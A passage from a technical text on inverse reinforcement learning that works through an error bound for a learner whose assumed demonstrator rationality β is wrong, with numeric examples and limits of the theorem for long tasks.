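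where $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ is the demonstrator's own largest loss in any available environment under the true reward. More demonstrations shrink the first term but not the second. If the only error is in β, the second term is at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{mis}} \le \left(\frac{\beta_{\text{true}}}{\beta_{\text{assumed}}} - 1\right)^2 \max_P\; \theta^{*\top}\mathcal H_P(\theta^*)\,\theta^*.$$

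At the fork, if the assumed β is 2 and the true value is 1.5, the bound is $0.0625 \times 0.21 = 0.013$. Doubling the relative error would make the bound four times as large.

The theorem requires one reward, close to the true one, that explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment. There may be no such reward for someone who panics only on icy roads. The allowed distance between the two rewards also shrinks with the square of the number of steps, so they have to be extremely close in long tasks. In the experiments by Villin and colleagues, with 100 steps and an assumed β of 20, the distance could be at most 1/202,000. For reward parameters of length 1, the true β would have to be within about 0.0001 of 20. Even at the fork, a single-step task, the theorem doesn't cover a learner that assumes β = 2 when the true value is 0.5.
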